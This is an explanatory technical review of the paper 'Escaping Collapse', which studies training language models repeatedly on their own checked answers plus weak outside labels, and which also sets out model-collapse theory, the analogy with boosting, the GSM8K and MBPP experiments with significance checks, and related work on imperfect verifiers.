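# "Escaping Collapse": training language models on synthetic data with weak labels

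## Training on model-written data: collapse, checking and boosting

Synthetic data is training data written by a model rather than by people. Developers of large language models use it more and more, partly because they have used up much of the good public text on the internet. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) studies how much curation a model needs if it trains on synthetic data repeatedly. Curation here means any step that brings in outside information, such as checking, selecting, correcting or adding answers. The paper finds that very little is needed. A model that trains on its own checked answers, plus outside answers that are mostly wrong, can learn to answer almost all of its training prompts correctly.

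The proof makes the strong assumptions that the check on the model's answers never errs and that the outside source gets at least some fixed fraction of answers right on any set of prompts it receives. That fraction can be tiny, but it cannot shrink to zero as the prompts get harder.

Kareem Amin, Alex Bie, Weiwei Kong, Umar Syed and Sergei Vassilvitskii work at Google Research in New York, and their co-author Sara Babakniya is at the University of Southern California. They posted the paper on 13 February 2025, revised it on 29 November, and published it at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They made the NeurIPS abstract more modest by leaving out two statements from the February version. In that version, they described the requirements on curation as "nearly minimal" and promised convergence even if almost all of the outside data is poor.

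### Collapse in one small calculation

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety when models train repeatedly on model-written data. The simplest case is estimating a mean. Suppose the first-generation "model" is the average of 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 10. It will typically differ from the true mean by about 1, which is 10 divided by the square root of 100.

For the second generation, throw the measurements away, draw 100 new numbers from a bell curve centred on the first estimate, and average those. The new estimate inherits the old error and adds a fresh, independent one of the same size. Variances of independent errors add up, so if the first estimate has variance $V$, the estimate at generation $t$ has variance

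$$V_t = t \cdot V.$$

After 100 generations the typical error is 10, as large as the spread of the original measurements, and it keeps growing.

Now keep everything instead. At generation $t$ the pile holds $t$ batches. The old batches average out to the previous estimate, and the new batch averages out to the previous estimate plus a fresh error. Since the new batch is only one part in $t$ of the pile, the estimate moves by only $1/t$ of that fresh error, which adds $V/t^2$ to the variance:

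$$V_t = V\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{t^2}\right) < \tfrac{\pi^2}{6}\,V \approx 1.645\,V.$$

The typical error in the example levels off near 1.28, however many generations follow.

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved that both results, the unlimited growth and the π²/6 ceiling, hold not only for means but for a broad class of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, in the limit of large samples. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, confirmed that keeping all the data prevents collapse under fairly ordinary smoothness conditions. They also constructed cases outside that class where the first model is excellent but the second can already be bad, even though the original data is still in the training set.

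The error can also stay bounded without shrinking. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by five of the six *Escaping Collapse* authors, derives the π²/6 figure again with almost no assumptions about the distribution. It then points out that a simpler method does better. Using only the first batch and ignoring all synthetic data keeps the variance at $V$, and this loses nothing because the later batches contain no new information about the true mean. If at least half of each new batch is real, however, the variance falls in proportion to $1/t$, the same rate as with purely real data.

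### An argument partly about words

The term "model collapse" comes from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced it in a 2023 preprint and popularized it in a 2024 *Nature* article. They trained each model on the output of the previous one. Nearly all the language models they trained this way tended to repeat phrases, according to Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*. Shumailov described collapse as "a phenomenon where models break down due to indiscriminate training on synthetic data" in Gizmodo's *AI Learning From Its Own Nonsense Might Just Self-Destruct, Experts Warn*.

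In practice, though, older data usually remains available when a new model is trained. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained small language models, of 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and they trained the next model from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. The error in predicting held-out stories rose from generation to generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

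The larger training set does not explain the difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with a purely synthetic collection that grew just as fast, the models still got worse, only more slowly. They also proved the first π²/6 bound, for linear regression. Two details make the experimental result a little less reassuring. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in the language experiment were already synthetic. In a parallel experiment on pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The error rose slowly, and the later models seemed to stop drawing details such as glasses.

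Whether a model has collapsed depends on the definition. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern the error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. Four concern the shape of the model's output, which may lose variance, merge or drop whole clusters of the data, lose rare cases, or include things that the real data never contained. The eighth concerns scaling, the rate at which extra data improves a model.

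These differences have led researchers to interpret the same graph in opposite ways. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator partly on its own pictures. Its error score doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off, which they called collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that the model had avoided collapse because its error had stopped growing.

Schaeffer and colleagues find that the 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues is similarly inconsistent about what counts as collapse. In one of the preprint's language-model experiments, the error on real text rose, fell back and settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's error, rather than growing without limit. Shumailov and colleagues still counted this as collapse, because later generations produced text that the original model never would have. Two kinds of collapse can also happen together for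 separate reasons. In the bell-curve example, if each generation re-estimates the spread as well as the mean, the spread shrinks towards zero while the mean drifts away from its original value.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming forecasts depend on deleting old data, and that the loss of rare cases is the danger to take seriously. Two of them also worked on the TinyStories experiments, so they are hardly neutral, but the count of definitions doesn't depend on their conclusions.

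*Escaping Collapse* is about falling accuracy on a task. Amin and colleagues want the model's chance of giving a good response to a prompt drawn at random from the training set to approach 1. If a wrong answer counts as an error, this fits with the definitions of collapse as rising error. The goal does not measure variety, so a model that had forgotten all but one correct way to solve each problem would still score perfectly.

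### Keeping the correct answers

By 2025 researchers could already make synthetic data useful on tasks with checkable answers by having a model attempt many problems, keeping the correct attempts, retraining on them, and repeating. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning before each answer, kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer, retrained the original model on it and started over. On a test of everyday common sense, their model scored 72.5 percent, against 73.0 percent for a model about 30 times larger that had trained directly on the answers. Caglar Gulcehre and colleagues (2023) introduced ReST, which draws many answers per prompt, ranks them with a second model that has learned human preferences, and also keeps human-written answers in the training data. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human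 Data*, simplified this into ReST-EM, which drops the human-written answers, checks only whether each answer is right or wrong, and retrains from the base model in every round. On competition mathematics and programming problems, their models improved more when trained on their own filtered solutions than on human-written ones.

This is consistent with the calculation with the mean, because the answer key is outside information and each round of filtering passes a little of it to the model. But that information reaches the model only through problems it can already solve at least some of the time. Zelikman and colleagues noted that a failed problem gives no training signal, so improvement ends once the model stops solving new ones. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that leads there. When Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary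 experiments, they got many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning, and they left it out. Their gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting to a small set of training problems.

Amin and colleagues therefore bring in outside answers for the problems the model fails to solve, even though most of those answers may be wrong. The idea that such unreliable help can be enough comes from boosting.

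### Boosting

Boosting is a classic method for combining many poor classifiers into an accurate one. In sorting emails into spam and not spam, for example, tossing a coin gets half of them wrong on average. A weak learner is a training procedure that does slightly better than the coin. It takes correctly labelled examples, with weights that set how much each one counts, and returns a rule whose weighted error is at most $\tfrac12 - \beta$, for some fixed $\beta > 0$. This bound must hold for any choice of weights.

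All examples start with equal weight. After the weak learner returns its first rule, the method multiplies the weight of every example that the rule got wrong by $e^{\theta}$ and divides the weight of every example that it got right by the same factor, where

$$\theta = \tfrac12 \log\frac{1+2\beta}{1-2\beta}.$$

It then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and calls the weak learner again.

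With $\beta = 0.1$ and a rule that is wrong on 40 percent of the weight, the factor is about 1.22. The weight on the examples the rule gets wrong rises from 0.40 to 0.49, and the weight on those it gets right falls from 0.60 to 0.49. These are now equal, so on the new weights the old rule does no better than a coin toss. The weak learner must beat a coin toss, so it cannot return that rule again. Each round moves weight to the examples that the rules so far have handled badly, and the final prediction is a majority vote of all the rules.

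Without the rescaling, each round multiplies the total weight by at most $\sqrt{1-4\beta^2}$, which is 0.98 in the example, so the total shrinks steadily. If the majority gets an example wrong, the method must have raised that example's weight at least as often as it lowered it, so the example still has at least its starting weight. Since the total keeps shrinking, the majority can get only a few examples wrong. After $T$ rounds these make up at most a fraction $e^{-2\beta^2 T}$ of the stack, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\beta^2$ rounds. For one percent error with $\beta = 0.1$, about 230 rounds are enough. The guarantee applies to the labelled examples in the stack and doesn't cover how the vote does on new emails.

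The best-known version is AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. It recalculates the factor each round from the rule's actual error. Schapire had shown in 1990, in "The Strength of Weak Learnability", that a strong learner exists for any problem a weak learner can handle. The subtitle of *Escaping Collapse*, "The Strength of Weak Data", echoes that title.

Amin and colleagues reverse the assumptions of boosting, which combines reliable examples with a poor learner. *Escaping Collapse* assumes that the learner is close to ideal, since it reproduces whatever mix of answers its training data contain, and that the outside answers are poor, with perhaps only a fraction $\beta$ of them good. The baseline is also lower. A blind guess at whether an email is spam is right half the time, but a blind guess at the solution to a mathematics problem is almost never right, so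 a source of answers needs only to beat zero. As in boosting, training concentrates on failures. It runs as a loop, and in each round the outside source receives only the prompts that the current model still gets wrong.

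## The tests on school mathematics and short programs

The theorem in *Escaping Collapse* is that such a loop can bring a model's accuracy on its training prompts close to 100 percent. It assumes a learner that reproduces the mix of answers in its training data exactly, which no real language model does. To test whether the training loop helps in practice, Amin and colleagues ran it on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using two sets of problems whose answers a program can check. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems with numerical answers, and its training set had 7,000 problems. MBPP contains short Python exercises, with 374 in the training set, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the exercise's tests.

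The loop ran for five rounds. In each round the model answered every training problem k times, with k = 8 for GSM8K and k = 32 for MBPP. If all k answers were wrong, the problem went to the weak labeler, the outside source of answers. Focusing means sending the labeler only these failed problems. The model then trained on its own correct answers together with the labeler's answers, right and wrong. The labeler's answers had a total weight α of 1/3 in the training data.

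Amin and colleagues compared this loop with simpler versions of it. The version with no curation trained on all the model's answers, right or wrong. The filter-only version, which corresponds to STaR and ReST, trained on the model's correct answers and had no labeler. The version without focusing kept the labeler and sent it the same number of problems as the model had failed, but chosen at random. All versions had the same number of training steps per round, so none gained from longer training. As a reference, they also trained a model for one round on the human-written solutions.

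### A labeler made from the same model

The labeler was also Gemma 2 2B, in its original state. It made a fixed number of attempts per round, 56,000 for GSM8K and 11,968 for MBPP, spread evenly over the problems it received. On GSM8K, the original model fails about 37 percent of the training problems in eight tries, so in the first round the labeler received roughly 2,600 problems and could try each one about 21 times.

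Amin and colleagues turned these attempts into weak data, the mix of good and bad answers that the labeler supplies, in two ways. For data A, the labeler passed on all the correct answers to a problem, or one random wrong answer if none were correct. For data B, they pooled the correct answers to all the problems and mixed in an equal number of wrong ones, so half the answers are correct even in B, which they call the weaker data. The theorem also covers a labeler that is right one time in a hundred, but none of the experiments tested a labeler nearly that weak.

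Both recipes need the answer key to sort the labeler's answers into right and wrong. The labeler is no better at mathematics than the model was at the start and contributes only extra attempts, so the outside information in these experiments comes from the key.

In the theory, the check applies only to the model's own answers. Amin and colleagues point out that checking the labeler's answers as well would make the problem trivial, since one could keep asking the labeler about each unsolved question until it gave a correct answer. Sorting is a reasonable way to simulate weak data of a known quality, but it doesn't show how well the loop would work with hurried human annotators, for example, who might all make the same mistake on the same question.

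The training also departs from the theory in two ways. The proof retrains the model each round on all the data so far. To save computing time, the experiments instead continued from the previous round's model and trained it only on the new data. A wrong answer from the labeler therefore dropped out of the data after one round, whereas in the proof it stays and later correct answers gradually outnumber it. Training only on new data also made the run without curation a harsh test, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw their models get worse when new text replaced old text in this way.

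The other departure concerns the model's own answers. In the theory the model trains on one correct answer per problem, chosen at random, but in the experiments it trained on all of them, as in ReST. The theorem also holds for this version, but in practice a problem that the model solves in all eight attempts contributes eight training examples, while a problem it solves once contributes one. The model's share of the data therefore favors easy problems, while the labeler's share favors harder ones.

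### School mathematics

After five rounds, the loop produced the best scores on the GSM8K test problems, which none of the models had trained on. Each model gave one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely next word.

| Method | Correct on GSM8K test problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 21.9 |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9 |
| No curation | 15.3 |
| Filter only | 37.1 |
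| Loop, data A | 44.6 |
| Loop, data A, without focusing | 42.0 |
| Loop, data B | 43.8 |
| Loop, data B, without focusing | 42.6 |

The original model's score is close to Google's published 24.3 percent, so the test setup seems sound. Without curation the model got worse, as expected from the research on collapse. The filter-only model did as well as the one trained on human-written solutions. With data A, the loop scored 7.5 points higher, even though its training data included wrong answers. Making half the weak data wrong, as in B, lowered the loop's score by less than a point.

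The theorem covers only the training problems. On these, the loop with data A got 57.4 percent right in a single try, compared with 49.7 percent for filter only. The gap was wider with eight tries per problem, at 84.3 percent compared with 72.8 percent. These scores are far from the near-perfect accuracy in the theorem, but the test ran for only five rounds and the learner is not ideal.

One test problem illustrates the improvement. Bill starts on the 3rd floor and takes the elevator to the floor that is 4 times his starting floor plus 6. After each of the first two rounds, the model wrote the correct expression, 4x + 6, but answered 3, the starting floor. After the third, it left out the multiplication and added 3 and 6 to get 9. After the fourth and fifth, it gave the correct answer, 18. Amin and colleagues picked this example to show progress, so it doesn't show how often the model corrected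 such errors. The model's answers did not get noticeably longer over the rounds, and wrong answers were longer on average than correct ones.

### Where the gain comes from

With data A, the loop kept most of its 7.5-point lead over filter only when focusing was removed. It was 4.9 points ahead without focusing, and focusing added the other 2.6. With data B, the loop was 5.5 points ahead without focusing, and focusing added 1.2.

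The loop also had twice as many attempts to draw on. Filter-only training had 56,000 attempts per round, eight for each of 7,000 problems. The loop had the same number plus another 56,000 from the labeler. Since the labeler is the original model and its answers are sorted using the answer key, much of the loop's advantage could come from having more correct solutions to train on.

A rough count makes this plausible. The original model is right in about 21 percent of single tries, so filter only starts with some 11,800 correct solutions. The first round of training uses 21,120 examples (330 steps of 64), so the model sees each solution almost twice. Extra solutions from the labeler would reduce this repetition.

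A fairer comparison would give filter only 16 attempts per problem, or let it use the additional 56,000 attempts on the problems it had failed. Amin and colleagues do not report such a run, so the experiment cannot separate the value of weak data from the value of more attempts.

Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached a much higher score with filter-only training. They repeatedly trained a Gemma 2 2B model on its own reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that led to correct answers, and raised its GSM8K score from 41.9 to 57.6 percent. The final scores are not comparable because their model's starting score was almost twice as high, but its gain of 15.7 points is about the same as the 15.2 points from filter-only training in "Escaping Collapse".

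The comparison that matters most for the boosting idea is the one with and without focusing, and there the test result is weak. The standard GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems. For a model that gets 44.6 percent of them right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.446 \times 0.554}{1319}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points. For the difference between two such models it is about 1.9 points if their errors are independent. A difference would then have to be about 3.8 points to pass the usual 95 percent threshold. The 7.5 points between the loop and filter only pass easily, and so do the 4.9 points without focusing. The 2.6 points from focusing do not.

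This calculation is somewhat too strict because both models answered the same problems, so the precision of the comparison depends on how often only one of them was right. If that happened on 20 percent of the problems, the threshold would drop to about 2.4 points and the gain from focusing would just exceed it, but at 30 percent the threshold would be about 3 points and the gain would fall short. The published totals aren't enough to determine which percentage is closer. They also include only one score per method, so they can't be used to estimate how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

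The evidence for focusing is much stronger on the training problems. With data A, focusing raised the share of problems solved within eight tries from 78.3 to 84.3 percent, and with 7,000 problems the standard error of that difference is below one point. Focusing should help most on these problems, since it supplies answers to the ones the model failed. Random selection also provides some focusing, since in the first round it would include about 37 percent of the failed problems by chance.

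### Short programs

On MBPP, the loop again did best on the training problems when it used focusing, but focusing gave no advantage on new problems.

| Method | Training problems, one try (%) | Training problems, 32 tries (%) | Test problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.7 | 69.8 | 27.4 |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 92.5 | 99.7 | 25.8 |
| No curation | 22.7 | 39.6 | 19.4 |
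| Filter only | 62.6 | 69.0 | 32.0 |
| Loop, data A | 69.0 | 84.0 | 32.8 |
| Loop, data A, without focusing | 59.9 | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Loop, data B | 65.8 | 83.7 | 31.6 |
| Loop, data B, without focusing | 55.6 | 70.9 | 31.8 |

The filter-only results show the limit that Zelikman and colleagues had described. The model became almost three times as likely to solve a training problem in one try, but the share it could solve within 32 tries stayed at about 69 percent. It had become more reliable on problems it could already solve. The loop raised that share to 84 percent, the clearest sign in these experiments that it works as designed. More attempts may again explain part of this gain, since the labeler could try each failed problem about 106 times in the first round.

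Without curation, the model's success rate in a single try did not change, but its success rate in 32 tries fell from 69.8 to 39.6 percent. Its attempts had become more alike, so the later ones added less. Single-try results on the training problems did not show this loss of variety, although the test score also fell.

On the test problems, filter only and the four versions of the loop all scored between 31.6 and 33.4 percent, and the loop without focusing scored highest. The standard test set has 500 problems, so the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to rank these five. The loop with data A improved on the original model by 5.4 points, but even that is slightly too small to be significant at the 95 percent level if the errors are independent.

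Amin and colleagues also see no clear winner here, and suggest the training set may be too small for the model to learn anything general. Results from the model trained on human-written solutions support this. It solved 92.5 percent of the training problems in one try but did slightly worse on the test than the original model, so it had mostly memorized the training set.

Focusing improved performance on the training problems in both collections. On the test problems, it helped a little on GSM8K and made no measurable difference on MBPP. Amin and colleagues still write in their revised abstract that focusing leads to better performance.

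### The labeler's accuracy over the rounds

Focusing makes it harder each round for the labeler to maintain the fixed fraction of correct answers that the theorem requires, because the remaining problems are the ones the model keeps failing. The fixed budget in the experiments counteracts this, because as the model improves, fewer problems go to the labeler and each one gets more attempts.

On GSM8K the labeler starts with about 21 attempts per problem. Once the model fails only 16 percent of the training problems, as it did after the fifth round with data A, the same budget allows about 51. This raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 66 to 93 percent for a problem that the labeler solves in 5 percent of its attempts, and from 19 to 40 percent for one that it solves in 1 percent.

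Amin and colleagues tracked the labeler's accuracy with data A. On GSM8K with focusing, accuracy stayed roughly level across the rounds, so the extra attempts made up for the harder problems. Without focusing, accuracy rose, because the labeler got more attempts per problem and the problems were no harder than before. On MBPP with focusing, accuracy fell, even though the budget allowed around 200 attempts at each remaining problem by the end. Five rounds are too few to tell whether it would have leveled off.

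## Whether the assumptions hold, and what later work found

### The check

The phrase "nearly minimal" in the February version fairly describes the outside answers, but it doesn't account for the check, which has to judge the model's attempts at every prompt in every round.

The bounds in that version show how the work divides. Suppose there are 7,000 prompts, the labeler gets one answer in a hundred right (β = 0.01), and the goal is 99 percent accuracy. If the labeler's answers have a total weight of 0.01 per round, the theorem asks for $T$ rounds with $k$ attempts at each prompt, where

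$$T = \frac{\log 200}{0.01} + \frac{2}{0.01} + 1 \approx 731, \qquad k = \frac{2\log 731 + \log 7000}{0.01} \approx 2{,}204.$$

That comes to as many as 11 billion checks. The labeler gives at most about 700,000 answers over the same rounds, because it solves at least 1 percent of the failed prompts each round and the ideal learner then rarely fails those again. Only about 7,000 of those answers have to be right, one for each prompt.

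Amin and colleagues reply that recognizing a good answer is often much easier than producing one, and that a program can check arithmetic or code. For such tasks, 11 billion checks may well cost less than 700,000 human answers. They leave uncertain or slow checks to future work.

Errors in the check would be serious because the loop gives them many chances to occur. If each wrong answer had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, the probability of at least one false pass in 2,204 wrong attempts at a prompt would be $1 - 0.999^{2204} \approx 0.89$. After a false pass, the loop would treat the prompt as solved, withhold it from the labeler and add the wrong answer to the training data, so the next model would give that answer more often. A check that always gives the same result for the same answer would make fewer such mistakes when the model repeats answers, but it would never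 correct the ones it made.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, criticize the assumption of a perfect check and study what happens without it. They use linear regression, in which a model learns coefficients $\theta$ that predict a number $y$ from inputs $x$. Their verifier, a checker that can be wrong, has its own estimate $\theta_c$ of the coefficients and accepts a synthetic example if

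$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c,$$

where $r$ sets how strict it is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. In each round the current model generates examples, the verifier rejects some, and the next model trains only on the rest. Yi and colleagues prove that the model's coefficients converge to $\theta_c$, the verifier's estimate, provided the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier gets the model there faster but does not change where it ends up.

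An example with a single number shows why. Suppose the true value is 0.7, the verifier's estimate is 1, and the first model's estimate is 0. The model generates a large batch of numbers from a bell curve centred on its estimate, with standard deviation 1, and the verifier accepts those between 0 and 2. The accepted numbers average 0.72, which becomes the next estimate. Repeating the step gives 0.92, then 0.98, and eventually 1. The error falls from 0.7 to 0.02 in the first round, then rises to 0.3, which is the verifier's error.

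Yi and colleagues found something similar with a small image generator. They trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then for 40 rounds on its own pictures. In each round, a verifier kept the most realistic tenth of the pictures for each digit. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real pictures, the generator's error score fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or even got worse. Their language-model experiment did not use a biased verifier, since it scored news summaries against human-written ones.

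The damage an imperfect verifier does depends on whether its errors are mostly in one direction. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues (2025) studied classification data with randomly wrong labels. According to Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, success in that setting depends on how often the verifier accepts right labels and how often it accepts wrong ones. Yi and colleagues describe the result as a sharp switch from complete failure to perfect accuracy. For example, if 60 percent of the labels are wrong and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the right ones but 30 percent of the wrong ones, right labels end up outnumbering wrong ones by two to one. A classifier that follows the majority can then recover from the wrong labels. But the ideal learner in *Escaping Collapse* reproduces the proportions in its data, so it would still answer wrongly a third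 of the time.

Even an exact check can do harm if it is too strict. Sheen and Zhou also use linear regression, but their verifier compares each generated answer with the true value and accepts it if the difference is at most $\delta$. When they updated only some of the model's coefficients and froze the rest, as developers often do to save computing time, lowering $\delta$ first reduced the error on new data and then increased it. Stricter checking makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them, so errors in the frozen coefficients affect the result more.

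Suppose the model has $d$ coefficients, of which training updates $s$, and learned them from $n$ real examples. It then generates $m$ answers with random variation $\tilde\sigma$. If this variation is larger than the model's typical error and $\delta$ is smaller, the part of the new error that comes from sampling is of the order

$$\frac{s\,\tilde\sigma\,\delta}{m} + \frac{s\,\tilde\sigma\,(d-s)}{m\,n\,\delta}.$$

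As $\delta$ shrinks, the first term shrinks and the second grows. They balance at roughly $\delta = \sqrt{(d-s)/n}$, which is about 0.07 in a simulation with 20 coefficients, 10 of them frozen, and 2,000 real examples.

*Escaping Collapse* has no such threshold because it treats each answer as either good or bad, but another of Sheen and Zhou's results applies more directly. If the model's answers to each question hardly vary, the verifier mostly keeps questions that the model already answers well, and training on them barely reduces its error. Filter-only training has the same limit.

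### The labeler

The labeler is guaranteed to answer at least a fraction β of any set of prompts correctly, even a set of one. For a single prompt, that fraction is either 0 or 1, and since β is above 0, the answer must be right. Taken literally, this means a developer could get right answers to all 7,000 prompts by sending them one at a time, with no check or synthetic data, even if the labeler makes many mistakes on larger sets.

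Boosting has the same feature. If all the weight is on one email, a weak learner must classify that email correctly. The requirement is harmless there because one of the two constant rules, "always spam" or "never spam", must be correct, but mathematics problems have no comparable fallback.

In practice the loop could still be useful if the assumption failed for some prompts. If the labeler could never answer 5 percent of the prompts correctly, the failed set could keep shrinking until it contained almost nothing else, and accuracy would stall near 95 percent.

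Amin and colleagues raise the objection that, if the labeler's answers can be checked, one could keep asking the labeler about the unsolved prompts. With β = 0.01, fewer than 1 percent of the prompts would remain unsolved after 459 rounds, and the model would need to train only once, at the end.

The main reply in "Escaping Collapse" is that the labeler's success rate would fall sharply without the model's answers. People who have solved the easiest programming problems in a set would solve a much smaller share of the rest. If they could correct an improving model's near misses, their success rate might hold up. This is plausible, but the proof assumes a steady success rate, and the experiments did not test the idea because the labeler never saw the improved model's answers.

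Amin and colleagues also argue that human answers are harder to check automatically than model-written ones, because a model can include reasoning in a form it can often verify. That may be true of long written arguments, but it does not apply to GSM8K or MBPP, where the answer key or the tests work equally well whoever wrote the answer.

Their last reply is that the loop needs a number of rounds of the same order as the simpler method, even though it checks only the model's answers. This is correct and mathematically interesting. But the number of rounds leaves out most of the work, because in each round the loop may check 2,204 answers per prompt, while the simpler method checks one for each prompt still unsolved.

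The fixed budget in the experiments also counteracts a falling β. If only one GSM8K problem were left, the labeler could try it 56,000 times, which would give it a 43 percent chance of solving a problem it gets right once in 100,000 attempts. But without the answer key to identify correct answers, more attempts would not raise their average share. The budget argument is stronger for human labelers, who can use the extra time to think longer or look things up.

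Focusing on hard prompts is also not always the best use of data. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) analyzed which examples to keep when training a simple classifier, assuming plentiful data and a nearly perfect selector. Keeping hard examples was best if the source of the labels was excellent, and keeping easy ones was best if it was poor. The loop, by contrast, adds outside answers to hard prompts without discarding the easy ones, but the result suggests that the benefit of focusing on hard prompts could depend on how good those answers are.

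### New prompts

The theorem covers only the training prompts, so a lookup table that stored every answer with its frequency would count as the ideal learner, even though it could not answer new questions.

The same idealization makes the labeler's weight α almost irrelevant, because the ideal learner learns from any example, however small its weight. Amin and colleagues call this curious and expect that a realistic learner would need some minimum weight. In the February version, they still concluded that computation, not the labeler's quality, is the only barrier to an arbitrarily good model. That conclusion follows only if the labeler's guarantee holds for every set of prompts.

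In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin and colleagues turned to new examples and dropped both the check and the labeler. Each round brings $n$ fresh examples with yes-or-no labels. Some labels are true and others come from the previous model, and the learner cannot tell which are which. It uses the standard method, empirical risk minimization, which picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on all the data so far. They proved that this method can stop improving once more than half of the new labels are synthetic.

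Their proof uses a rare case that makes up a fraction $1/n$ of the examples. With $n = 100$, the first batch misses the case 37 percent of the time, and the model has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, each later appearance of the case brings either the true label or a copy of the model's mistake. If a share $p$ of the new labels is synthetic, and $p$ is more than half, the chance that copies outnumber true labels from the first of these appearances onward is $2p - 1$, or one half when $p$ is 75 percent.

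For $n = 100$ and 75 percent synthetic labels, the proof guarantees a resulting long-run average error of only about 0.06 percent. But more data of the same kind never removes this error, and it affects a rare case. Schaeffer and colleagues considered the loss of rare cases the most serious danger of collapse.

Other learning methods avoid the trap. One occasionally releases a model that answers at random, though few developers would want to do this. The synthetic labels in the next batch are then right half the time instead of repeating one mistake, so correct labels are in the majority. A more practical method relies on the learner knowing the previous model's answers, since any label that disagrees with them must be correct. The method learns where the disagreements lie and uses them to correct the model, whose error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$ over $t$ rounds for any synthetic share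 below 100 percent. Both methods assume that labels from outside are always correct, while *Escaping Collapse* requires much less of its outside source.

### What accuracy leaves out

The accuracy goal does not measure variety, and the loop in the proof tends to leave the model with a single right answer to each prompt. The ideal learner can only repeat answers from its training data, so if the first model could not produce any right answers, they must all come from the labeler. Once the labeler has solved a prompt, the model almost always produces that answer in at least one of its k attempts, so the prompt does not go back to the labeler.

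Selection can also remove variety that a model had at the start. Damien Ferbach and colleagues (2024) analyzed models that train repeatedly on the outputs people prefer. According to Yi and colleagues' summary, such a model converges on the highest-reward outputs and loses diversity. If a check only separates right answers from wrong ones, all right answers have the same reward, so the model could in principle keep producing several different ones.

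An average score can also hide a widening gap between skills. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on accumulated synthetic data and estimated how well it had mastered each skill that GSM8K requires. Some strong skills, such as handling money, improved, while weak ones such as algebra and scheduling got worse. The estimates are rough because a language model assigned skills to each problem and no expert checked the assignments.

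Luo and colleagues' remedy resembles focusing. In each round the model writes new problems that target its weak skills, a second step selects those on which the model's plausible answers disagree, and a stronger outside model verifies the answers. After five rounds Llama scored 81.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 78.3 percent at the start and 80.0 percent after training on human data alone. Without the targeting it scored 76.2 percent, worse than before any training. Targeting therefore added 4.9 points, more than the 2.6 points from focusing in *Escaping Collapse*, although some of the overall gain may come from the outside model. Luo and colleagues did not measure the separate skills again after training, so it is unclear whether the weak ones caught up.

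Accuracy can collapse even when a program grades every answer. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models on competitive programming problems with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. A program rewarded only correct solutions. In one run of the 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in the first 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. In a larger set of 20-step runs, the average success rate peaked at 34 percent and ended at 17 percent. Penalizing the model for moving too far from a reference version did not prevent the collapse. GRPO, a more recent training method, raised the scores, but they still fell by about as much.

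Lin's explanation is that the model narrows its answers to brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. Only the success rate was tracked during training, so the loss of variety is still a hypothesis. The damage was hard to undo. Another 20 steps of training from the step-50 model ended at a success rate of 81 percent, while the same training from the step-150 model ended at zero.

This does not contradict the theorem, because in the proof every correct answer stays in the training data, while reinforcement learning discards each batch after using it. Amin and colleagues also trained their models only on new data, which makes their experiments closer to Lin's setup than their proof is. Their GSM8K scores were still far above the starting level after 1,650 training steps, so discarding old data does not by itself make a model collapse within that time.
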